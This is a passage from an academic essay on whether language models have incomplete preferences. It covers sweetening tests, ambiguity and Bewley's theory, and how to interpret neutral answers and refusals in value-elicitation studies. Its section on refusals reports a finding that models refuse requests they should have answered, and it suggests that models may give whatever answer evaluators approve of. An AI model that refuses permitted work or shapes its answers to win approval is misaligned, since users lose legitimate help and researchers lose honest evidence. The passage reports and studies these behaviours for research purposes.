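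Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this problem can be serious. They asked nine models about 18 dilemmas in Korean, usually collecting 40 answers to each, and counted the dilemmas in which a model's most common letter stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped. This would happen in about 34% of dilemmas if a model chose at random. It happened in all 18 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in 11 for Claude Opus 4.8.

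When Won and colleagues changed how they accessed the models and allowed them to reason, the share of dilemmas with repeated letters fell to 22% for both models. They also measured how far the answers to each dilemma were from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model was indifferent about nearly everything. For Claude Opus 4.8, part of the fall in repeated letters came from switching to a different software client, before the researchers turned on reasoning.

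Won and colleagues do not claim that the later answers are the models' true values, and reasoning might create a preference that did not exist before. Even so, it is hard to interpret the earlier letter choices as considered indifference. The dilemmas were deliberately difficult, so letter habits may be less common in ordinary comparisons. The experiment shows that a model can split evenly when both orders of the options are combined, even if its answers would follow the content under other conditions.

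Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, count answers that change with the order of the options as violations of completeness. This classification seems no better supported, because an agent that is indifferent between options satisfies completeness and may choose between them in any way, including by their order.

A model with a gap in its preferences might not recognise it, either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell when an imaginary agent's preference list left a comparison undecided. In some tests they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", even when the researchers rewrote the list in ordinary language. Models may do better or worse with their own preferences than with those supplied in a prompt, but the result is a reason not to assume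 that a model picks a special letter whenever it detects a gap.

### A sweetening test for a language model

The sweetening test starts with two outcomes, x and y, that a model chooses equally often. Researchers improve x to get x⁺ and confirm that the model chooses x⁺ over x. They then ask the model to choose between x⁺ and y. If it is indifferent between x and y, it should now favour x⁺. If x and y are incomparable for the model, it may still choose x⁺ and y equally often.

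Suppose that, in a Thurstonian model, the utilities of x, y and x⁺ each have a variance of 0.5, x and y have the same average utility, and x⁺ beats x 84% of the time. If all the random variation is independent, x⁺'s average utility must be 1 unit higher than x's, so x⁺ should also beat y 84% of the time.

The variation in x and x⁺ is unlikely to be independent, since they are nearly the same outcome. Whatever makes 3,000 dollars seem attractive on one occasion will also make 3,100 dollars seem attractive. If ρ is the correlation between the fluctuations of two options, v and w, the probability of choosing v over w is

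$$P(v \text{ over } w) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_v - \mu_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_w^2 - 2\rho\sigma_v\sigma_w}}\right)$$

Suppose the improvement is worth 0.1 units and the correlation between x and x⁺ is 0.99. The variance of their difference is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.1. The model chooses x⁺ over x with probability Φ(0.1/0.1) = Φ(1), again 84%. If y varies independently of both, the probability of choosing x⁺ over y is Φ(0.1/1), or 54%. A model that is indifferent between x and y could therefore reliably choose x⁺ over x and still split its choices almost evenly between x⁺ and y. Researchers would need about 630 answers for a result of 54% to be two standard errors from an even split.

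A larger improvement helps, but how large it must be depends on the noise, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. The table gives the expected share of choices for x⁺ over y. The last column describes a model that picks at random unless the improvement is worth more than 3 units, in which case it always chooses x⁺.

| Improvement to x | Indifferent, noise of 1 | Indifferent, noise of 5 | Incomparable, picks at random |
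|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 66% | 50% |
| 4 | over 99% | 79% | 100% |

The original even split gives no information about the noise, because options with equal average utility are each chosen 50% of the time however much the utilities fluctuate. Researchers therefore have to try improvements of several sizes, since one that is too small will be lost in the noise and one that is too large will make x⁺ preferable to y even if x and y are incomparable. If the system is indifferent between x and y, the share of choices going to x⁺ should rise steadily as the improvement grows. If x and y are incomparable, the share should stay flat at first and then rise. The test will not find incomparability if its range is narrow compared with the noise.

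A flat stretch in the curve could also have causes other than incomparability. A model that always answered "A" without reading the options would give an even split at every step, but it would fail the preliminary check that x⁺ beats x. A large letter bonus could flatten the start of the curve even for a model with complete preferences, so researchers should examine each order separately, and ideally the probabilities of the two letters. The model could also be switching between two complete rankings, as in the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted. If half the answers follow a ranking that puts y far above x and half follow one that puts x far above y, a modest improvement to x will not change the answers in either half.

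Researchers should also improve y in a separate set of questions. Some pairs will split evenly over twenty answers by luck, even though the model slightly prefers y. That preference could cancel the effect of improving x, but it would strengthen the effect of improving y. A model close to indifference should respond to each improvement.

No published study seems to have run this test on a language model. Mazeika and colleagues came close when they compared money with a car, but they tried only three sums. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $4,000 over the car, provided the extra $1,000 is large compared with the noise. If every sum from $2,000 to $8,000 tied with the car, GPT-4o could not be indifferent in all those cases and still prefer more money to less.

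In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used improvements more systematically. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. Sixteen model configurations compared each of the seven versions with 30 fixed statements, answering 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given outcome and statement if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The average pass rate was 59.5%, although the models chose the better of two versions about 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

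Some of the failures may be small fluctuations, since a slight fall at any of the seven steps counts as a failure. A large fall would be more troubling, because neither indifference nor stable incomparability explains why a model would choose an improved outcome less often. Ajayi and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.4 reason raised its pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6%, which suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from answering without reasoning first.

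Ajayi and colleagues' measure cannot detect incomparability, because a model that chose each option half the time at every step would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average rate of choosing the outcomes hardly rose as they improved. This would be consistent with incomparability, but it could also be because most choices were close to unanimous, as the paper reports. If Opus 4.6 already chose an outcome every time, or never chose it, a modest improvement could do little to raise the rate. To run the sweetening test on these data, researchers would have to select the pairs in which the original outcome and the fixed statement were chosen equally often, then check whether the three better versions were chosen more often than the statement.

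## Ignorance about outcomes, probabilities and one's own preferences

Someone offered either a horse or $5,000 may hesitate because she knows too little about the horse. It may be young, healthy and worth twice that, or lame and expensive to keep. Her hesitation could be mistaken for indifference or incomparability, but a few facts about the horse would end it. The outcomes in forced-choice studies are mostly described in single short sentences, so language models often have to choose with as little information as she has.

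### Three kinds of ignorance

A model may lack information about what an option involves. For example, "You receive a horse" doesn't specify the horse's age or health, who pays for the stable, whether the owner may sell the horse, or what it would mean for a program to receive one.

A model may instead have information about what the options involve but not about how likely their results are. For example, a prompt might offer a choice between $10 million for malaria nets and $30 million for nets if an untested vaccine passes its trial, without indicating how likely the vaccine is to pass.

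A model may not know what it prefers. A model choosing between translating contracts and cataloguing photographs of moths could know exactly what both jobs require without knowing which it would choose after trying them. Yamin and colleagues found that the costs models reported explained their decisions poorly, so a model can decide in a fairly regular way without being able to describe how.

In all three cases a forced-choice question returns "A" or "B". The language model may assume a typical horse and give the same answer every time, or it may assume different horses on different occasions. If it imagines a sound horse in seven samples out of ten and a lame one in the other three, and chooses accordingly, it will take the horse 70% of the time. The Thurstonian model would record a mild preference for the horse, although the language model has a strong preference for the sound horse and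 a strong preference against the lame one.

A person can have a preference even when she doesn't know exactly what she would get. In Savage's theory, she assigns a single probability to each possible outcome and averages the outcomes' values, weighted by those probabilities. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of getting a horse worth $9,000 to her and a 30% chance of getting one worth $1,000, the average is $6,600, so she prefers the horse to any smaller sum of money. Her preference is complete, though it may change when she sees the horse. Other theorists doubt that people always have such probabilities, or need them.

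### Betting on an unknown urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, raised this doubt with a thought experiment that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) retells. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another contains 50 of each. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn. On Savage's theory, each colour must then have a probability of 1/2 in both urns, so these people should not mind which urn they bet on either.

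Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. If they prefer to bet on red from the known urn, Savage's theory implies that their probability of red from the unknown urn is below 1/2. If they also prefer to bet on black from the known urn, the same is true of black. The two probabilities add up to less than 1, but they must add up to 1. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. He nonetheless considered the behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe it.

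Tak and colleagues gave language models a similar choice, between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, a far stronger aversion to unknown probabilities than people usually show. The models may partly be repeating a famous answer, since Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks. The format may also contribute, because a forced-choice question always puts two options side by side. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people's aversion seemed to disappear when they evaluated only one of the bets.

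A utility function can fit a model's choices perfectly even when no probabilities could explain them. If a model always prefers either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one, and is indifferent between colours, then a utility of 1 for bets on the known urn and 0 for bets on the unknown one predicts every choice. The choices also contain no cycles. We would notice the problem only by comparing the bets on red with the bets on black.

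Letting people divide their money between possible outcomes provides more detail than a choice between two urns, which shows only which urn they pick. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses an experiment in which one of three states has a known probability of 1/3 and the other two share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Someone who arranges to receive the same amount in both uncertain states has a known 2/3 chance of getting it. The closer the two amounts are, the less she depends on the unknown proportions.

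### Preferring only when every probability agrees

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, made the distinction precise by removing completeness from a version of Savage's theory. A person then has a set Π of probability distributions instead of a single one. She prefers x to y only if every distribution in the set gives x a higher expected utility:

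$$x \succ y \iff E_\pi[u(x)] > E_\pi[u(y)] \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the untested vaccine passes its trial. An investor thinks the probability that it will pass is between 0.3 and 0.6 and cannot narrow it further. If every pound is worth the same to her, her expected gain from buying the ticket is £100 times the probability, minus the price. The last column shows what she would do if she put the probability at exactly 0.5.

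| Price | Expected gain at 0.3 | Expected gain at 0.6 | With the whole range | With 0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | £5 | £35 | Prefers to buy | Prefers to buy |
| £45 | −£15 | £15 | No preference | Prefers to buy |
| £70 | −£40 | −£10 | Prefers not to buy | Prefers not to buy |

She would buy the ticket at any price below £30 and sell one at any price above £60. Between those prices she has no preference. Someone with a probability of 0.5, by contrast, would buy at any price below £50 and sell at any price above it.

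A slightly better ticket may not give her a preference. If the prize rises to £110 and the price stays at £45, her expected gain ranges from −£12 to £21, so some of the probabilities still favour buying and others don't. In a sweetening test, she would respond just like the tenant torn between living near her work and living near her mother, so the test cannot distinguish a gap caused by ignorance from one caused by conflicting values.

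Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, which means that the investor keeps to her existing plans unless she prefers a new alternative. At £45 she has no preference, so she would not buy the ticket, and if she already had one she would not sell it. Bewley claims that inertia is consistent with rationality, but not that rationality requires it. He thinks it explains why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If the investor's range is 0.3 to 0.6 and her neighbour's is 0.5 to 0.8, no price suits both. If his range is 0.7 to 0.9, she would sell him the ticket for £65.

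When there is no status quo, Bewley's theory makes no prediction about choices between options a person cannot rank. Bewley accepts that Ellsberg's results therefore neither support nor contradict it. The same applies to a forced choice between a ticket and £45 when the person has neither to begin with. Either answer is consistent with the theory, and neither reveals a preference.

Researchers could add a status quo to the prompt by telling a model that it has £45 and may exchange it for the ticket, and in a separate conversation that it has the ticket and may exchange it for £45. A model that followed Bewley's theory would refuse both exchanges, while one with a single probability of 0.5 would accept the first and refuse the second. A habit of answering "no" would also produce two refusals, so the researchers would need to include tickets with a known probability of 0.5, which the model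 should be willing to buy.

Bewley proposed an experiment of this kind in which people would bet on the age of a stranger in a photograph and could later exchange one bet for another. He worried that participants would expect further offers, because one version of inertia applies only to offers that come as a surprise. This may matter less with a language model, because researchers can make each offer in a new conversation.

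### Choosing when a choice is required

Bewley's investor can decline to trade, but a forced-choice question does not allow that. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, study someone whose justifiable preferences are incomplete but who has to decide anyway. They describe her with two preference relations. Her "objective" preferences are those she could convince other people are right. Her "subjective" preferences cover every pair, and other people cannot convince her that they are wrong. Under their axioms, both relations use the same set C of probabilities and the same utility function. She objectively considers f at least as good as g if

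$$E_p[u(f)] \ge E_p[u(g)] \text{ for every } p \in C$$

This is essentially Bewley's rule. When she has to choose, she compares the worst cases, and considers f at least as good as g if

$$\min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)] \ge \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(g)]$$

Two axioms connect the relations. Consistency requires her to keep every objective preference when she has to choose. Caution requires her to treat a certain option as at least as good as an uncertain one if she cannot justify the reverse. The ticket's worst expected payout is £30, so if she has to choose between the ticket and £45, she takes the £45 every time, although she has no objective preference between them.

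Her choices still give evidence of her ignorance if we also ask about the opposite ticket. A ticket that pays £100 if the vaccine fails has between a 0.4 and 0.7 probability of winning, so its worst expected payout is £40. She would take £45 over this ticket too. Someone who assumed she had a single probability would conclude that she thought success and failure were each less than 45% likely, the same contradiction as with Ellsberg's urns. By varying the sum of money, we would find that she values one ticket at £30 and the other at £40. These values add up to £70, but owning both tickets would guarantee £100. The £30 shortfall equals the width of her probability range, 0.3, multiplied by the £100 prize.

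We can recover the range only because she follows the worst-case rule. If she instead chose one probability from the range, such as 0.5, her forced choices would fit Savage's theory perfectly and show no sign of a gap. Gilboa and colleagues explain that if the complete preference satisfies the usual independence axiom, it uses a single probability from the set. A study of forced choices might therefore find ambiguity aversion in one model, a consistent probability in another and a letter habit in a third, even if all three were equally ignorant. Its results would partly reflect the rule each model uses to fill the gaps.

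The worst-case rule is also extreme, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. If the range ran from 0.01 to 0.99, the investor would take £2 rather than a ticket that could have a 0.99 chance of paying £100. They mention alternative rules under which she considers only some of the probabilities in the set.

Someone who must choose between bets on two states, with no information about which will occur, may call the bets equal because nothing favours either. But if a fair coin decides which bet she gets, she has a 50% chance of winning whichever state occurs, so she may reasonably prefer the coin to either bet. If she thought each state had a probability of exactly 1/2, the coin would make no difference to her. Adding the coin as an option could therefore reveal that an even split between the two bets came from ignorance about probabilities.

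The theory is the closest formal account of what a forced choice does to an incomplete preference, but it covers only gaps that come from a person's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues assume that she can rank any two options whose results do not depend on which state occurs, so her tastes have no gaps. They note that gaps in tastes also make preferences incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2021) propose separate measures of how incomplete someone's beliefs and tastes are, and ways of eliciting each that give people an incentive to answer truthfully.

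### Supplying the missing information

We can separate ignorance from incomparability by supplying the missing information and seeing whether a preference appears. Bewley's theory gives this test a formal basis by assuming that a person's preferences are complete once she knows which state has occurred. If the investor learns that the vaccine has passed its trial, she knows the ticket is worth £100 and prefers it to £45. If she learns that the vaccine has failed, she prefers the £45.

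Partial information may not be enough to give her a preference. If new evidence narrows her probability range to between 0.5 and 0.6, her expected gain at £45 is between £5 and £15, and she will buy. If it narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.5, her expected gain is between −£5 and £5, and she still has no preference. A lack of preference that persists after some new information could therefore still be due to ignorance.

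Researchers could start with a vague outcome and a fixed sum that a language model chooses equally often, such as the horse and $5,000. They would then repeat the question with several complete versions of the outcome, some with a sound horse and some with a lame one. If ignorance about the horse caused the even split, the model should choose the sound horse over the money and the money over the lame horse. Researchers should also test versions with irrelevant details, such as the horse's name, because extra text alone can change a model's answers.

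The sweetening test is still needed in addition to the information test. Someone who judges the possible horses to be worth $5,000 on average is indifferent for now, but she too will form a preference once she learns facts about the horse. The table shows what to expect from each test.

| Why there is no preference | One option improves slightly | The missing facts arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent after averaging over unknown facts | Prefers the improved option | Usually prefers one option |
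| Ignorant, with a range of probabilities | May still have no preference | Usually prefers one option |
| Incomparable whatever the facts are | May still have no preference | Still has no preference |

The last row is the hard case. Suppose a model has to choose between saving a language with forty speakers and saving a rare orchid. Researchers tell it how many stories and songs would disappear with the language, which insects depend on the orchid, and whatever else it asks about, and it still shows no preference. The natural conclusion is that the options are incomparable for the model, but someone who believes that all preferences are complete can always say that another fact is missing. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which facts they consider relevant.

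The missing fact might also be about the model itself, which may have a preference between the language and the orchid that it has not yet discovered. The model can only be ignorant of a preference that exists, so this suggestion needs some evidence, such as a consistent tendency in how the model acts. Without it, we would just be assuming that the model's preferences are complete.

### Whether information creates the preference

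If a preference appears only after the chooser gets more information, the information may have created it. Someone who can't decide between learning the oboe and learning Welsh might try the oboe for a month and then prefer it. She may have discovered that she liked it more all along, or she may have come to like it through practice. Letting a language model do two tasks before choosing between them raises the same problem, because its earlier work becomes part of the text it bases its answer on. Telling a model which task it usually chooses is worse, since its answer may simply match what it was told.

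Stating a plain fact in a prompt can affect more than a model's beliefs. Yamin and colleagues found that adding a probability to the prompt changed the costs they inferred from a model's decisions. Similarly, giving the horse's market value may suggest to the model that it should choose by price.

One safeguard is to predict the new preference from the model's earlier choices. If the model has consistently chosen larger sums over smaller ones and sound animals over lame ones, researchers can predict what it will choose once it is told that the horse is sound, worth $9,000 and easy to sell. A correct prediction suggests that the model used the facts to apply preferences it already had. There may be no earlier choices that would support a prediction about the language or the orchid.

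Researchers can also repeat the experiment from the same starting point, which is impossible with people. They could give a model the same complete description in a hundred separate conversations and let it reason before it answers. If it chose the orchid nearly every time, that would be some evidence that it already had a preference and discovered it by reasoning. If it chose the orchid in half the conversations and the language in the other half, with equal confidence, it would more plausibly be making up its mind afresh each time. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a slant in the description could push every conversation toward the same choice.

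### Recognising that a comparison is open

A simpler approach would be to ask the model whether it has enough information to choose. This works only if models can recognise when the information they have does not settle a comparison. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b with questions about the preferences of imaginary agents. The questions included comparisons that the agents' stated preferences did not settle, and each type of question was asked 30 times.

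In one task, the prompt contained an agent's ranking of individual items and a question about which of two bundles the agent preferred. Suppose someone likes pizza most, then sushi, then burgers, then soup. She should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and soup, because she ranks pizza above sushi and burgers above soup. But the ranking does not show whether she prefers pizza and soup to sushi and burgers, because she might care most about getting pizza or about avoiding soup.

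When the ranking settled the answer, the models were almost always right. When it did not, they said so in at most 20% of cases, for every model and type of ranking. They nearly always chose the bundle containing the agent's favourite item, even when that was the bundle's only item and the other bundle had about twenty, and they rarely mentioned that this rule was an assumption. When the models could write code, they built the same assumption into their programs.

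The models were generally better at detecting missing facts than incomparable options. In one test, GPT-5.2 correctly identified the answer as unknown in 42% to 50% of cases where the agent had never ranked an item, but in none of the cases where the agent had ranked every item and the bundles were still incomparable. If this pattern extends to a model's own choices, the model may detect that it lacks information about the horse more readily than that its values do not settle a choice.

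A second task produced more varied results. The prompt listed 150 comparisons among 100 items, and the model had to work out whether the agent preferred one item to another. The answer could be determined if a chain of comparisons connected the two items, but not otherwise. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice version that included "not enough information to decide" as an option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

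| Model | Open, free answer | Open, multiple choice | Settled, free answer | Settled, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b seem very good at recognising open comparisons, but they also often wrongly judged settled ones to be incomparable because they stopped before finding the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, always committed to an answer when it answered freely. When it was also offered "not enough information" as an option, it recognised every open comparison but got only a third of the settled ones right. If half the comparisons were open and all those new errors were wrong uses of "not enough information", Claude would have been right only about 60% of the time when it chose that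 option.

These experiments test how models reason about preferences given in a prompt, not what they prefer themselves. A person can be bad at such puzzles and still notice when she is torn between two careers, and a model might likewise notice gaps in its own preferences that it would miss in an imaginary agent's. It might also do worse, since it has no list of its own preferences to consult. The results do show that a model may say "I can't decide" because it didn't finish searching or because that option was offered. When a model names an option without hesitation, it may have filled a gap in its preferences with a simple rule, such as choosing whichever bundle contains the best single item. Applied consistently, that rule never produces a cycle, so the resulting choices would fit a utility function perfectly.

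## What a refusal to choose can mean

Hosseini and colleagues' multiple-choice test showed that how often a model declines to choose depends partly on which answers the researchers permit. Studies of what models value have the same problem. Many of them also count several kinds of non-answer as one, although each kind may have a different cause.

### Four kinds of non-answer

Suppose researchers ask a model whether a town should build (A) a library or (B) a swimming pool, and instruct it to answer with a letter. The model may reply that the two are equally good, or that the choice depends on whether the town already has a pool. It may decline to take sides, or it may ignore the instruction and write a paragraph about public spending.

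Suppose a model is asked to choose between a library and a pool. If it answers that they are equal, researchers can improve one slightly and see whether the model then prefers it. If it answers "It depends", that implies certain facts would settle the choice, so researchers can supply them and ask again. A refusal implies nothing about either option. An answer outside the required format may still contain a choice, such as "The library, surely", but a program that looks only for an option's letter will miss it.

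Mahajan and colleagues let models choose either option, answer "equal", or give a fourth answer that combined "it depends" with "I cannot decide". A model that lacked facts and one that had all the facts but could not rank the options would both have to give the fourth answer. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then sorted every reply into these four classes. An outright refusal had no class of its own, so it probably counted as "it depends". Buchanan and Foster's completeness index groups together even more kinds of reply. It makes no distinction between a refusal, a question about the investor's age and a choice given in a longer sentence.

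Mahajan and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so even a model that gave neutral answers to every question may have favoured those answers only slightly.

### A rule against answering

Economists usually attribute a person's delay in choosing to her preferences or her lack of information. They seldom need to consider whether someone has trained her not to answer, but developers do train language models this way. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that developers typically fine-tune models to win the approval of the people who evaluate their answers. An evaluator would probably mark down a reply that ranked people by nationality or religion, so a model could learn to avoid giving such rankings whether or not it preferred some groups to others.

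A model that is forbidden to make recommendations may refuse to choose whether or not it has a preference, as an estate agent might under the same rule. Researchers therefore can't infer from the refusal alone that the model is indifferent, or that it has a preference it isn't stating.

Rules can also apply where nobody intended them to. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jifan Zhang and others that found models systematically refused some requests they should have answered. If a model declines to compare a library with a temple, the word "temple" may have triggered a rule about religion. In that case, we could learn nothing from the refusal about how the model compares public buildings.

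A model following a rule may give the most acceptable of the permitted answers instead of refusing. Its non-answer then takes whatever form the researchers have offered, which makes the best-known experiment on neutral answers difficult to interpret.

### Lives on a five-point scale

Khan and colleagues suspected that the unequal exchange rates between lives in *Utility Engineering* came from forcing GPT-4o to choose. They asked it to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in that study. They presented each pair in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1. GPT-4o rated its preference from 1, "strongly prefer Option A", to 5, "strongly prefer Option B", with 3 meaning "no preference". A second version removed the midpoint, leaving four ratings.

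With five ratings available, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair, so each country's average score was exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four ratings, the scores were uneven, and GPT-4o appeared to favour some countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these are largely produced by how researchers ask, and warn against treating an artefact of the method as a property of the model.

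A habit of choosing the first or second option cannot explain the uneven scores. Suppose GPT-4o always answered "somewhat prefer Option A". Each country would score 0.67 when listed first and 0.33 when listed second, for an average of 0.50. Something about the countries must have affected the answers, but it was not necessarily a preference. Any agent that considers two options equal and has to pick one needs some way to break the tie. It might, for example, always name the country it associates more strongly with poverty.

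This explanation works when each option saves one life. It doesn't explain the exchange rates, which Mazeika and colleagues derived from outcomes with different numbers of lives. If GPT-4o valued all lives equally, it would prefer saving ten lives to saving one, so it would have no tie to break. Yet in the fitted utilities, one Japanese life is worth about ten American ones. Either GPT-4o did not treat lives as equal when it gave those answers, or the fitted curves misrepresent its answers, which is possible because small errors in the curves change the rates considerably. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged ratings instead of deriving exchange rates from curves.

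The other interpretation is that the midpoint let GPT-4o give the answer that evaluators approve of, since nearly everyone would approve of "no preference" between a life in one country and a life in another. However, if GPT-4o had a strict rule against ranking nationalities, it should also have refused the four-point question, but it gave ratings. Any such rule must therefore have been weak enough for an instruction about the format to override.

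Khan and colleagues' other experiments provide a partial check. Five models, including GPT-4o, compared 600 pairs of cover letters. The two versions in each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The scale again included "no preference", but the ratings varied widely, so the models did not choose the midpoint whenever it was available. This fits the idea that they reserve it for sensitive subjects. It fits the artefact interpretation equally well, because one letter may be better than another, whereas the two lives differed only in nationality.

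The cover letters also show that removing a midpoint is only one of many changes that can affect the result. Varying the number of ratings between four, five and six changed the scores significantly for five of the six cultural dimensions, though the effects were small. Rating each letter separately instead of comparing the two changed the scores for three dimensions. Asking for reasons first had the largest effects. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a scale with a midpoint reveals the true preference and that removing the midpoint distorts it.

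A better test would keep the five-point scale and ask GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving five from another. A model that values lives equally should strongly prefer to save the five. A model that follows a rule against comparing nationalities might still answer "no preference", and a model with the exchange rates reported in *Utility Engineering* would sometimes prefer to save the one. But a model trained to say that all lives have equal value would also choose the five, so this test could not distinguish a trained statement of equality from indifference between equal numbers of lives.

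For some purposes, the cause matters less than how the model is used. If hospital software forces a model to choose between two patients, it removes the midpoint, as the four-point scale does, so the uneven ratings are a reason for concern. An assistant that can ask the doctor to decide is more like a model using the five-point scale.

### Leaving out the neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues studied how permitting neutral answers affects the agreement between two rankings of a model's stated preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The first ranking came from abstract questions, 1,200 per model, which asked which of two values should generally take priority and presented each pair in five wordings and both orders. The second came from 3,000 concrete dilemmas that put the model in roles such as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each action the model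 chose counted as a win for the values that supported it and a loss for the values that supported the alternative.

The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. When they could give neutral answers to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When neutral answers were available in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

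Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings because including them would have produced too many ties, and their results depend on this choice. If a model has to say whether creativity generally matters more than privacy and has no firm view, its answer may depend on the question's wording, which will not recur in the dilemmas. Leaving out neutral answers removed such comparisons from the abstract ranking. The comparisons that remain are mostly ones on which the model has a steady view, so the ranking agrees better with the dilemmas.

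In the dilemmas, the same step removed nearly all the evidence for some models. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. But a model that was neutral 98% of the time would have made a choice in only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas, which is very little evidence for ranking 16 values. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items will often have a correlation as high as 0.3 or as low as −0.3 by chance. We would expect low correlations from rankings based on too few answers, so the ones found here are not good evidence that the models' values changed between the two sets of questions.

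Discarding neutral answers may conceal agreement between a model's responses to abstract questions and its responses to dilemmas. A model that answers "it depends" to nearly all of both has been very consistent, but the correlation between them covers only the few cases in which it chose. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that researchers explicitly model neutral answers in future instead of discarding them.

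The higher correlation also has two interpretations. Neutral answers may have removed noise, leaving a ranking that the model applies in particular cases. Or the model may have chosen only when the approved answer was obvious, such as putting truthfulness before creativity, and given the approved answer in the dilemmas too. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the correlation was higher for more capable models. This fits both interpretations, since more capable models may be better at applying their values and at recognising what evaluators want.

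Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own abstract ranking into its instructions and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value in the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to the stated ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. If the models had already been using this ranking, restating it should not have moved their choices away from it. A simpler explanation is that the models' neutral answers were accurate. Every model had answered neutrally in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and the instructions then told it to act as if it had a strict order over all 16 values.

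Moving from abstract questions to dilemmas is also a rough version of the information test, because a dilemma supplies facts that an abstract question leaves out. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models, which were often neutral about values in the abstract, mostly chose an action when given a specific case. This suggests that many of their neutral answers were due to missing facts. Versions of Mistral 3 8B remained neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" in about 70% of them. All the models received the same dilemmas, so these differences must come from the models, but the cause could be incomparability, a trained rule or just a habit of choosing one of the last two options.

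### People who do not have to choose

People also behave differently when they can decline. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia. He found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. A forced-choice question would have recorded a preference between them.

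An option to choose nothing draws more people from some alternatives than from others. In experiments that Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson published in 2003, offering this option reduced the appeal of compromise products, which are middling in both price and quality. People who are unsure but have to choose may settle on a compromise because it is easy to defend. *Rejectable Choice Sets* suggests that an option to choose nothing may change people's choices even if nobody takes it. If language models react similarly, adding "equal" to the permitted answers could change how a model compares the other two.

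A non-answer is more informative when the chooser gives something up to make it. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants choose between a lottery and a sure sum of money, or put off the decision for a week. In an invented example, the lottery pays £20 or nothing, the sure sum is £8, and committing to either now adds 20p to the prize. Someone who is indifferent should take the 20p, since she loses nothing by committing. Someone who waits has given up money to keep both options. In his dissertation, *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness*, Danan explains that the small bonus was meant to rule out indifference, which makes the experiment close to a sweetening test. Participants gave up the bonus to postpone often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that people's preferences are significantly incomplete.

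Even a person with complete preferences might pay 20p to wait, because she will know in a week whether she needs the cash. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies an agent who leaves her options open whenever she is in doubt. Under standard assumptions, even the slightest indecision makes such an agent always prefer flexibility, so she would never give up an option to avoid temptation. Most people sometimes do, for example by not buying biscuits they would be tempted to eat. The link between indecision and postponement must therefore be more complicated than this rule.

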